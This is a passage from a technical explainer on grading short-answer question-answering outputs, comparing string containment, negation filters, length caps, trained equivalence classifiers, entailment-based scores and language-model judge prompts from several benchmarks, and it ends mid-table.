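Wang and colleagues took 100 grading errors for each system's answers to Natural Questions and sorted them by hand. The table combines the results for the four systems they graded by containment. The last row shows false acceptances, and the other four rows show false rejections. The examples come from Wang and colleagues' definitions of each kind of error.

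| Kind of error | Share of the 400 errors | Range across the four systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 43.8% | 29–60% | "the photosynthetic process" for "photosynthesis" |
| Synonym | 20.0% | 12–37% | "a medical practitioner" for "physician" |
| Only part of the reference | 18.3% | 10–30% | "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci" |
| Same information, arranged differently | 12.5% | 7–16% | "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010" |
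| Reference present, but the response is wrong | 5.5% | 5–6% | The reply about Hemingway and Fitzgerald |

Only 22 of the 400 errors were false acceptances. This fits the totals for Natural Questions, where 1.1% of all graded responses were false acceptances and 14.7% were false rejections. For these systems, containment was mainly too strict, even though its best-known fault is leniency.

Two features of the study keep the count of false acceptances low. The annotators' guidelines counted a reply like response 5 as correct, so it could not appear in the last row. The questions also came without documents or suggested answers from the user, so the models had to produce the reference answer themselves. The 5.5% is a reasonable guide to plain quiz questions graded under those guidelines. The share should be higher on a benchmark that counts false side claims as errors or puts the reference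 answer in the prompt.

Synonyms account for 37% of the errors on ChatGPT's answers and 12% on GPT-4's, while paraphrases account for 29% and 60%. These differences may partly reflect how the sorters separated the two categories, since paraphrases and synonyms are hard to tell apart. Together the categories make up 66% and 72% of the errors, a much smaller difference.

A longer answer gives the program more text to search, but the exact words of the reference still have to be in it. For example, "6" fails against the reference "six" unless the program converts one form to the other. Cleaning the text can also create mismatches. Wang and colleagues removed symbols and source links from Bing Chat's replies, and in the example they print, Venus's orbital period of "224.7 Earth days" became "224. 7 Earth days", which would no longer match a reference of "224.7".

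Tran excluded PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, because several models scored 0% on it. Tran attributes those scores to the matching program and the output format.

### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to grade less text. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, needed grades for about 98,000 answers to *SQuAD* questions to train a program that predicts whether an answer is correct. They had the model fill in a form with a short answer and a detailed one, and graded only the short answer. The rest, including the form's markup, made up about four-fifths of what the model wrote.

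If a model gave response 4 in this form, the short field would presumably hold "Virgil van Dijk", and containment would rightly reject it. Response 3 would still pass, because a model that names both men as scorers can put both names in the field. For response 5, the field would hold "Wout Weghorst" and pass, while the false match result would go in the ungraded field. Extraction therefore handles denials but not lists, and it leaves side claims ungraded.

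Having the model fill in a form also causes some failures. In Alves and Vermeersch's main run, 1.9% of the outputs stopped before the model had closed a field. They completed the form automatically and graded whatever the short field held. A benchmark that discarded these outputs or marked them all wrong would get a different score from the same answers.

Keeping only the first few words is a cruder form of extraction. Cut to four words, responses 3 and 4 become "Virgil van Dijk and" and "It was not Wout", which both correctly fail. But "Wout Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk both scored" would pass, and the correct sentence "The scorer was Wout Weghorst" would fail. The cut did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' test because their prompt had already asked for three words.

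#### Filtering out negations

A negation filter rejects or flags a response that has a word such as "not" near the reference. Tran used a regular expression to do this for every model except Mistral, whose longer answers needed a full reading. On the five responses, a filter that looks for "not" directly before the reference catches the denial and leaves the other grades unchanged.

A pattern for detecting denials has to be narrow, since "Wout Weghorst, not Virgil van Dijk" contains "not" and is correct. But a narrow pattern can easily miss wrong responses. "Wout Weghorst did not score" puts the negation after the name, and "Many people think it was Wout Weghorst, but van Dijk scored" has no negative word. Each new pattern catches one more phrasing but may also reject some correct responses. For example, a filter that treats "none" as a denial would reject "It was none other than Wout Weghorst".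 A filter is best used to choose responses for a person to read.

#### Capping the length

Alves and Vermeersch added a length limit to containment. If the reference has r tokens and the answer has n, an answer that contains the reference passes only if

n ≤ max(5r, r + 15)

The limit is five times the reference's length or 15 tokens more than that length, whichever is larger. If each word counts as one token, a one-word reference allows an answer of 16 words. For references of four or more words, the limit is five times the length, so a four-word reference allows 20.

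They introduced the cap to stop a model from passing every *SQuAD* question by repeating the entire passage. The cap works well for that purpose but does little against the other faults. Responses 3, 4 and 5 still pass because they have eight, nine and nine words, and the limit for "Wout Weghorst" is 17.

A list also fits under the limit, since 17 words leave room for eight two-word names. If the reference is a year, the limit is 16 words, and a response listing 16 consecutive years passes if the right one is among them.

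The cap causes some false rejections. Under Alves and Vermeersch's rule, an answer that fails the containment test can still pass if its token F1 is at least 0.8. But an answer that contains the reference and exceeds the cap is more than five times as long as the reference, so its token F1 is below 2r/6r, or one third, where r is the reference's length. A correct 20-word sentence about Weghorst therefore fails. The surname alone also fails, with a token F1 of 0.67.

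The table adds each repair separately to plain containment. The first column assumes that the model puts its direct answer in the short field.

| No. | Response | Short field only | Negation filter | Length cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | "Weghorst" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
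| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

None of the three repairs catches the response that names two scorers. To reject it, a program has to recognise van Dijk as a rival answer, which it can't do from the reference alone.

Some benchmarks also store wrong answers. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, lists correct and incorrect options for each question. For these questions, Alves and Vermeersch found the option with the highest token F1 against the model's answer and accepted the answer if that option was correct.

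If the World Cup question stored "Virgil van Dijk" as a wrong option, this method would reject responses 3 and 4 and accept the other three, including the surname. All five verdicts would be correct, but this depends on van Dijk's name having three words and Weghorst's two, so that a response with both names overlaps more with the wrong option. The method would also reject the correct response "Wout Weghorst, not Virgil van Dijk", which scores 0.50 against the right name and 0.67 against the wrong one. It also requires someone to write plausible wrong answers for every question.

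### The case for containment

Containment still has practical advantages. Like exact match, it takes almost no compute and always gives the same response the same grade, whereas a company can change or withdraw a judge model. Anyone who doubts a grade can find the matching string and see why the program accepted the response.

Containment also stays accurate through a change in style that can cause a model judge to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that it graded Bing Chat's long replies, which their GPT-3.5 judge had graded poorly, about as well as it graded the other chat systems' replies.

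Tran had another reason to keep containment as the main grader: the model judge did not meet the accuracy standard in the research plan, which Tran fixed before generating the models' answers. A simple rule with known faults may be preferable to a more capable grader that misses its standard. Tran still reported the judge's grades and the full readings beside the containment results.

The rule still depends on its reference list. In Alves and Vermeersch's test set, which averages 1.7 different references per *SQuAD* question, 81% of the answers counted as correct. With one reference per question, the figure fell to 74%.

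Grading errors matter less when the effect under study is large. Tran found that giving Mistral the correct answer turned 49 wrong answers into right ones, while asking again turned 2. Correcting the 49 to 39 doesn't change the conclusion, because no plausible grading error could account for the difference.

Another of Tran's results depended more on the choice of grader. Under the research plan, a message that did not contain the answer counted as effective if it repaired at least 15% of errors. For Llama-3 8B, one such message repaired 15 of 160 errors by containment, or 9.4%. With grades from the model judge, corrected by a full reading wherever the judge and containment disagreed, it repaired 24 of 160, exactly 15%. But by the same grades, nine of those 24 answers had already been correct before the message, and containment had wrongly counted them as errors. After removing such questions,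 Tran found a rate of 10.1%. The choice of grader affected both which answers counted as errors at the start and which counted as repaired at the end.

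## Can a trained model tell that two answers mean the same?

Exact match, token F1 and containment all compare strings. To train a program to compare meanings instead, researchers need a definition of when two answers count as the same and a large set of human judgments.

### A definition of answer equivalence

Bulian and colleagues supplied both. Their raters saw a question, a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the reference answer and a second answer from a question-answering system. They then worked through up to four yes-or-no questions:

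1. Is the second answer completely different from the reference?
2. Would it give the person asking at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

A rater stopped after answering "yes" to question 1 or question 2. The second answer counted as equivalent to the reference if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. The last two questions only recorded why an answer failed.

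Unlike token F1, this relation can give a different result if the two answers are swapped. For a question asking which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, the reference is "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If the longer answer had been the reference, the shorter one would have left out a cause.

The raters gave 14,170 ratings to 8,565 answer pairs from *SQuAD*'s development questions. Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance that works with any number of raters, was 0.84.

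The table applies the definition to the five responses about the World Cup goal.

| No. | Response | Completely different? | Same information, nothing misleading? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | "Weghorst" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | No | No, it adds a false scorer | No |
| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | Yes | Not asked | No |
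| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | No | No, it adds a false result | No |

Under the definition, a false side claim is therefore an error, whereas Wang and colleagues tell annotators to disregard it. But a rater has to know who won to reject response 5. The reference "Wout Weghorst" doesn't contain that information, so the rater has to find it in the passage or already know it.

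### BEM, a classifier trained on the ratings

BEM (BERT matching), Bulian and colleagues' program, predicts these verdicts. It is a version of BERT, a small language model that researchers use mainly to classify text. It takes the second answer, the reference and the question as a single input and returns the probability that the two answers are equivalent. A probability of at least 0.5 normally counts as a pass. If there are several references, a pass against any one is enough, as with exact match.

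The training data were another 9,090 rated pairs. To produce them, Bulian and colleagues split *SQuAD*'s training questions into five parts and trained five question-answering models, each on four parts. Each model answered the questions in the part it had not trained on, and raters judged the answers that differed from the reference.

Bulian and colleagues also tested which inputs help the model. On one system's answers, a version given only the two answers predicted the human verdict 89.3% of the time. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. They suggest that too few training examples depended on the passage and that the long passage added irrelevant text. In a sample they inspected, only 2% to 3% of pairs needed a close look at the passage, so they left it out of the model's input.

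That choice makes BEM usable where no passage exists, but it also removes the evidence that the raters had for deciding whether an added detail was misleading. The systems behind the training data also copied all their answers from a Wikipedia passage, so they rarely invented extra details, and BEM was trained on few examples of more specific answers that were false. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that, in a small experiment, BEM generally accepted the more specific answers of generative models, which may include invented details.

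BEM can also confuse words that are close in meaning, such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday". *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) found many such errors on questions unlike those in *SQuAD*.

### Rules from quiz competitions

Quiz organisers have decades of experience in deciding whether a contestant's answer is close enough. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes CFMatch and its successor, which draw on the rules of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, a US organiser of school and college contests, and of the television show *Jeopardy!*. The researchers dropped rules that apply only to speech, such as those on pronunciation, and adapted the rest into seven.

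| Rule | Reference and response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-known aliases are acceptable | "Kate Mulgrew" and "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" | Correct |
| 2. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | "16–20 feet" and "18 feet" for a giraffe's height | Wrong |
| 3. Less detail is acceptable if the essential information is there | "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" and "Alexander Fleming" | Correct |
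| 4. More detail is acceptable if it doesn't contradict the question or the answer | "2009" and "August 3, 2009" | Correct |
| 5. Shared words do not make two answers equivalent | "group A" and "group B" | Wrong |
| 6. Irrelevant or inaccurate information makes an answer wrong | "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the largest city in France" | Wrong |
| 7. A correct answer may be missing from the list | "2015, 2017" and "2022" for a Golden State Warriors championship | Correct |

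The rules handle four of the five World Cup responses well. The response that gives only the surname passes. Li and colleagues require an answer naming Joseph Robinette Biden to include at least "Biden", so "Robinette" alone would fail. They also reject "beetle and Formicidae" where the reference is "beetle", because the response adds a wrong insect family. The response that adds van Dijk as a scorer fails for the same reason. The rules are less clear about the response with the false match result. It could pass under rule 4, since it contradicts neither the question nor the name Weghorst, but under rule 6 an inaccurate statement makes the answer wrong.

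PEDANTS applies the rules in two steps:

1. One classifier predicts the type of question (who, why, how, what, when, where or which), and another predicts which rules are relevant.
2. A final classifier combines those predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words of the question and both answers, and decides whether the response is correct.

All three are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. CFMatch had only the final classifier, without the predictions about question type and rules.

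The first step lets the required word overlap vary with the question. "Joseph Biden" and "Joe Biden" have a token F1 of 0.5, as do "2021" and "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS is meant to accept the name but reject the year, because the second question asks when Biden became president. A year is enough when the question asks only for a year, so Li and colleagues accept "1945" for the year the Second World War ended, although the reference gives the full date.

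For training, Li and colleagues combined the 9,090 pairs from *SQuAD* with 3,989 that GPT-4 had written and labelled after being shown a few examples of each rule. GPT-4 was least reliable on numbers and often treated "2008–2010" and "2010" as equivalent. The researchers therefore checked 300 more of its examples by hand, mainly ones involving numbers, and corrected 180 and removed 65. They did not check most of the other generated examples individually, so some wrong labels probably remain.

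PEDANTS takes up only 5 MB and grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. But its vocabulary is also small, and for words that were not in its training data, it relies on little more than word overlap. Li and colleagues say it may fail to match "cold" with "chilly", for example.

Two of the rules require facts that comparing the answers cannot provide. Rule 7 requires knowing that the Warriors also won in 2022, and rule 6 requires knowing that a statement is inaccurate. The example for rule 4 has the same problem. The reference "2009" confirms the year but not the day, so "August 14, 2009" would look just as good.

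### Grading by entailment

Entailment is a more general way to compare meanings. One statement entails another if a person who accepts the first should also accept the second. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two statements in order and gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither).

A short answer like "Weghorst" is not a statement, so the grader first has to combine it with the question. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the question and the reference as one statement and the question and the response as another, then test whether each statement entailed the other.

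In one of their examples, the question is where the body best absorbs iron. The reference becomes "Fe is best absorbed in the body in the duodenum", and the response is "Iron is best absorbed in the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the reference entails the response, but not the other way round. The human annotator had accepted the response.

Yao and Barbosa ran the test on EVOUNA's 15,045 responses to Natural Questions:

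- In 10,061 cases, each statement entailed the other.
- In 514, only the response entailed the reference, so the response was more specific.
- In 1,000, only the reference entailed the response, so the response was less specific.
- In 3,470, neither entailed the other.

They counted all but the last group as correct, because EVOUNA's guidelines accept answers at different levels of detail. Their verdicts agreed with the human ones on 88% to 93% of responses, depending on which system wrote them. A second human annotator agreed on 96% to 97%. For Bing Chat's long replies, entailment matched the human verdicts on 88.1% and containment on 82.3%.

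Less specific answers can also receive partial marks. Yao and Barbosa had GPT-3.5 write out the steps from the reference answer to the response. Getting from "Oak Island" to "Nova Scotia", for example, requires the added fact that Oak Island is in Nova Scotia. Human annotators were less likely to have accepted answers that needed more steps and added facts.

Yao and Barbosa expected the more specific answers to be better than equivalent ones, and called them "superior". On Natural Questions, the odds that a person had accepted such an answer were 1.35 times those for an equivalent answer. On TriviaQA, the odds were only 0.17 times as high, so an answer with extra information was more likely to be wrong than an equivalent one.

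One possible explanation is that if a response entails the reference, adding another claim doesn't remove the entailment. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" entails "Wout Weghorst scored", so a test of whether the response entails the reference accepts it. This test correctly rejects the denial that containment accepts, but it still accepts a response that lists several candidates.

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, test only whether the response entails the reference. They skip the rewriting and give the question with each answer to a ready-made NLI model. In a second version, they add a flag c, which is 1 if the response contains the reference string and 0 otherwise. With e as the probability of entailment, the probability that the response is correct is

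P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁e + w₂c

They fitted the two weights on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The formula as printed has no constant term, so with positive weights it could never give a probability below 0.5 and would accept every response. The fitted version presumably includes a constant term.

For the comparison with human verdicts, Balamurali and Cheng collected 3,000 responses from five models to questions from five sets. Three people judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and the majority decided.

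| Grader | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| BEM | 82.3% |
| NLI model alone | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| NLI model with containment flag | 84.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 89.9% for the combined method, which doesn't match these results. The 0.9-point gap between the combined method and GPT-4o is also small enough to be chance. GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, which may have lowered its agreement. Still, the NLI model is far smaller than GPT-4o and did about as well in this test.

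### CAP: a score for eight kinds of answer

In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) sort answers into eight classes instead of marking them correct or wrong. They rank the classes from best to worst, with the first three roughly level. Their metric, Context-Aware Precision (CAP), should give higher scores to answers in better classes.

CAP uses a small language model to rewrite the reference and the response as statements, and an NLI model to compare them in both directions. Each direction receives a score D, which gives full credit for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and nothing for contradiction:

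D = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → response) + 0.15 × D(response → reference)

The score for each kind of answer follows by arithmetic if the NLI model is always certain and right about the logical relation, using no facts beyond the two statements:

- An equivalent answer has entailment in both directions, so it scores 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.
- The reference entails a partial answer, but the partial answer is neutral towards the reference. The score is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895.
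- An answer with an added claim entails the reference, but the reference is neutral towards the answer. The score is 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.405.
- A contradiction in both directions scores 0.

The next table lists the classes in Yotkova and colleagues' order. The examples are illustrative answers to "Name three cities in Europe", with "Paris, Rome and Vienna" as the reference. The last column gives CAP's mean score for each class, based on 1,638 human-classified answers to other questions.

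| Class | Example | Idealised score | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Paris, Rome and Vienna" | 1 | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | "Vienna, Paris and Rome" | 1 | 0.87 |
| Alternative but correct | "Berlin, Oslo and Prague" | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Correct with valid additions | "Paris, Rome and Vienna, which are all capitals" | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| Partial | "Paris and Rome" | 0.895 | 0.78 |
| Correct with false additions | "Paris, Rome, Vienna and Cairo" | 0.405 | 0.38 |
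| Wrong | "Cairo, Lima and Tokyo" | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Contradictory | "Europe has no cities" | 0 | 0.04 |

Partial answers score higher than correct answers with valid additions, both in the arithmetic and in the measured means, which reverses the researchers' own order. In pairs with one answer from each class, CAP gave the answer with valid additions the higher score only 16.3% of the time. Yotkova and colleagues attribute the reversal to the 0.85 weight, which rewards answers that the reference entails.

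Changing the weights wouldn't solve the problem. If α replaces 0.85 and λ replaces 0.30, a partial answer scores α + (1 − α)λ and an answer with an added claim scores (1 − α) + αλ. The difference is (2α − 1)(1 − λ), so with λ below 1, partial answers score higher when α is above 0.5, and answers with additions, including false ones, score higher when α is below 0.5. The intended order places partial answers between valid and false additions, which no weights can do if both kinds of addition have the same score.

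Alternative correct answers pose a similar problem. Neither the correct alternative "Berlin, Oslo and Prague" nor the wrong answer "Cairo, Lima and Tokyo" entails or contradicts the reference. The measured means for these two classes do differ, probably because most questions allow only one answer, so a wrong answer often contradicts the reference. The NLI model may also have learned some facts during training.

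#### Results and limits

CAP followed the intended order better than five established metrics. Its rank correlation with that order was 0.60, compared with 0.27 for the next best, COMET, a metric designed for machine translation. In pairs of answers from different ranks, CAP gave the better answer the higher score 77.7% of the time, while COMET did so 61.1% of the time. The comparison did not include BEM, PEDANTS, earlier entailment graders or a model judge, so it doesn't show whether CAP improves on them.

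The test answers were also probably easier to sort than those a model gives naturally, because they were written to fit a class. Yotkova and colleagues took questions and reference answers from three multiple-choice sets, mostly on school and university subjects, and told Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write an answer for each intended class. People relabelled 18.6% of the 8,827 examples, and their labels agreed well with the intended classes (kappa = 0.78). Each of these examples had only one human label, so the study didn't measure how often two people would choose the same class.

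The rewriting step also adds errors. For questions with several sentences of background, reviewers judged 32.9% of the rewritten statements unusable and another 9.6% changed in meaning. Even a perfect NLI model would misgrade such answers, because it would be comparing the wrong statements.

### Why the reference cannot settle a side claim

The next table shows the difficulty with added claims by applying the idealised entailment labels to the World Cup responses and to one extra response that gives the true result of the match. The labels depend on the assumption that the surname identifies Weghorst.

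| Response | Response entails reference? | Reference's relation to response | Idealised CAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Wout Weghorst" | Yes | Entailment | 1 |
| 2. "Weghorst" | Yes | Entailment | 1 |
| 3. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | Yes | Neutral | 0.405 |
| 4. "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | No | Contradiction | 0 |
| 5. "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | Yes | Neutral | 0.405 |
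| Extra: "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands lost the match" | Yes | Neutral | 0.405 |

The fact that Weghorst scored doesn't show whether the Dutch won, so a grader that relies only on the reference can't tell the true result from the false one. It must either accept added claims, including false ones, or reject them and mark some fully correct responses wrong.

Yotkova and colleagues' measurements show the same weakness. For six pairs of answer classes, they report the AUC, which is the chance that a random answer from the better class scores above one from the worse class. Guessing would give 50%. CAP reached 98.2% for exact answers against wrong ones, but 69.5% for answers with valid additions against those with false additions, the lowest of the six. It still beat guessing, which the idealised labels alone would not predict. Some false additions may contradict the reference or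 the question, and the NLI model may recognise others as false from its training.

The researchers also had people classify about 3,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B. Of these, 552 were correct answers with valid additions and only 29 were correct answers with false ones. The prompt had asked for concise answers without elaboration, so false additions may be more common when models write freely. For GPT-4o, the mean CAP score was 0.40 for answers with valid additions and 0.37 for those with false ones, although the second mean comes from only six answers.

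Yotkova and colleagues suggest dividing answers into parts and testing each one separately. This would separate "the Netherlands won the match" from the correct name, but the reference would still contain no evidence about the result. They also suggest using NLI models with more world knowledge. Such a model could reject the false claim if its knowledge included the result, but its verdict would then depend on whether that knowledge was correct.

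## How does a language model used as a judge grade an answer?

A model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers using rules written in a prompt. The prompt usually includes a few examples, and the model returns a label. Unlike a classifier such as BEM, the judge is not trained on thousands of rated answer pairs. Because the rules are ordinary text that anyone can rewrite, two studies that both report using "a model judge" may apply quite different standards.

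### SimpleQA's grader

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues use a version of ChatGPT as the judge. A program inserts the question, the reference answer and the response into a fixed prompt, and the judge replies with a single letter for one of three labels, without an explanation. It has no search engine or source document, which makes it a reference-only judge, so any other information it uses comes from its training.

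| Label | Definition | Sample reply to the World Cup question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the whole reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

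The prompt illustrates the labels with replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, and adds rules for difficult cases:

- **Hedging.** A response may express doubt if it gives both daughters' names and nothing false. A wrong statement is still wrong with a hedge, so a reply that offers Malia and Sasha as one of three possible pairs is incorrect.
- **Numbers.** The response must agree with the reference to its last significant figure. If the reference is "120k", both 115k and 124k pass, because they round to 120k, and 113k fails. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.
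- **Missing details.** A response may omit what the question already implies. "San Francisco" is enough for "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city.
- **Spelling.** A misspelt name passes if it is clearly the same person.

Some of the examples conflict with the rules. The one-word reply "Malia" appears among the incorrect answers, although it doesn't contradict the reference. A longer reply that gives Malia's name and admits to not knowing the other daughter's name appears under "not attempted". Both should be "not attempted" under the definitions.

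Another example accepts "1.75" as a height when the reference is "1.73 m". It is meant to show that a response can leave out the unit, but the number breaks the rule on significant figures. The prompt doesn't set a priority between rules and examples, so a judge could reasonably grade such an answer either way.

### The scores built from the labels

Suppose the judge labels c responses correct, i incorrect and n not attempted. Wei and colleagues calculate three scores:

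- Overall correct = c / (c + i + n)
- Correct given attempted = c / (c + i)
- F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n), the harmonic mean of the other two

Models can rank differently depending on which score is used. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38.2% of all questions right. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% unanswered and got 28.9% right overall. But it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, a higher share than GPT-4o's. The F-scores were closer, at 38.4% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

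The F-score can still reward guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a guess raises the expected F-score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The actual threshold is lower. Consider one more question, on which a guess has a chance q of being right. Abstaining adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score. Guessing adds 2 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator. Comparing the two results shows that guessing is better when

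q > c / (2c + 2i + n + 1)

A model gains from any guess whose chance of being right is more than roughly half its current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 40%, that threshold is about 20%.

Benchmark makers can use a penalty for wrong answers to set how sure a model must be before guessing helps its score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's probability of being correct, q, is above p/(1 + p). With a penalty of 9, for example, the model has to be more than 90% sure.

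Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set the penalty for an incorrect answer at 1. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct. When the benchmark came out, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

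### The five responses under SimpleQA's rules

SimpleQA's grader should handle four of the five World Cup responses correctly. "Wout Weghorst" matches the reference. "Weghorst" doesn't contain the whole reference, but the prompt tells the grader to put meaning above form and to accept "Michelle" for "Michelle Obama", so the surname should pass. The response that names two scorers closely resembles one of the prompt's examples of an incorrect answer, and the denial contradicts the reference.

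The grade for response 5, "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match", is unclear. It is correct by the definition, because it contains the reference and its false claim about the result doesn't contradict the name of a scorer. However, the prompt's rule on hedging allows doubt only if the response "contains no incorrect information or contradictions". A judge that applies this condition to every response should mark response 5 incorrect.

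Even then, it would need to have learned who won during training. One example of a correct answer includes the times of Weghorst's goals and another the birth dates of Obama's daughters, none of which appear in the references. These examples suggest that Wei and colleagues wanted extra details to pass, but no example of a correct answer includes a false detail, so they don't resolve the matter.

### Other prompts draw the line elsewhere

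AA-Omniscience keeps many of SimpleQA's rules and its example that accepts 1.75 for 1.73. It adds a fourth label, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. If the reference is 24.8, the answer "25" is partially correct. Such answers neither add to the Omniscience Index nor reduce it.

The two benchmarks also grade hedged guesses differently. One of AA-Omniscience's examples asks who devised a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. The response admits to not knowing but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the reference answer is Ginet. AA-Omniscience labels this response "not attempted", but it is incorrect under SimpleQA's rules because it also suggests Goldman.

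This choice can move scores noticeably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly, and ten of the incorrect answers are hedged guesses between two names. Relabelling those ten as "not attempted" leaves overall correct at 40% but raises correct given attempted from 40% to 44%, the F-score from 40% to 42%, and the Omniscience Index from −20 to −10.

The examples in AA-Omniscience's prompt also conflict. One labels "100.2 million" correct for "100 million", but another labels "28.1 million" only partially correct for a reference of 28 because it gives more detail than required. By that reasoning, an acronym with its full name added should also be partially correct, but another example labels such an answer correct. Response 5 could therefore be labeled correct for its direct answer, partially correct for its extra detail, or incorrect because that detail is false.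 Such responses should be rare on this benchmark, since Jackson and colleagues tell models to reply with just the answer.

#### A rule that accepts any correct part

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a much more lenient rule in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five models to write in a warmer, more caring style and measured whether this made the models produce more factual errors. They graded the replies with GPT-4o, using a judge prompt they wrote for long answers because the replies ran to several hundred characters.

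The judge receives the question, the response, the correct answer and a stored incorrect answer. It must mark the response correct if any part of it agrees with the correct answer. It may mark the response incorrect only if the response directly contradicts the correct answer or agrees with the stored incorrect one.

This prompt restores part of the containment rule. One warm model in the study was given a TriviaQA question about the North African country where the fashion designer Yves Saint Laurent was born. It correctly replied that he was born in Oran, Algeria, but added that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually left Oran for Paris in his late teens. Under this rule, the false addition does not affect the grade.

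Unlike containment, the rule rejects a response that mentions the correct answer but denies it. However, if "Virgil van Dijk" is the stored incorrect answer, the response that credits both van Dijk and Weghorst agrees with both stored answers and meets the conditions for both labels. Such mixed responses may be fairly common in the study, because in some tests the user's message included a wrong answer or rejected the right one, and a model could easily discuss both.

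The prompt has no label for abstentions. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" and "I cannot" and, in three of their four question sets, removed the responses that contained them. This filter would also remove a warm reply that begins "I can't imagine how hard this week has been" and then answers the question. On TriviaQA, the search flagged 147 responses from the warm version of one model, Mistral Small, and 14 from the original. Some of the 147 may be complete answers that contain a sympathetic phrase, but the counts don't show how many.

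#### Rules for rival answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote a stricter rule on rival answers. They were comparing ways of estimating a model's uncertainty and used GPT-5 to judge which responses were right. A response is correct if it clearly gives the reference answer or an unambiguous synonym and doesn't also give a conflicting answer. A response that offers several candidates fails unless all of them are right. The judge ignores explanations and accepts extra context that doesn't contradict the main answer. Of the two difficult cases, the response with two scorers therefore fails, and the one with the false match result passes.

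In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the judge accepts a response that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer. The paper studies whether a model's wording conveys the right amount of confidence, so the judge has to ignore hedges and treat a random guess as an attempt. "Implies" amounts to the entailment test written as an instruction, so a judge that applies it literally would accept the response that names two scorers.

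The table applies the five sets of rules as written, but a real judge may not follow them exactly. The column for Ibrahim and colleagues assumes that the stored incorrect answer is "Virgil van Dijk".

| No. | Response | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | Ibrahim and colleagues | Goloburda and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
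| 2 | "Weghorst" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst both scored" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Unclear | Incorrect | Correct |
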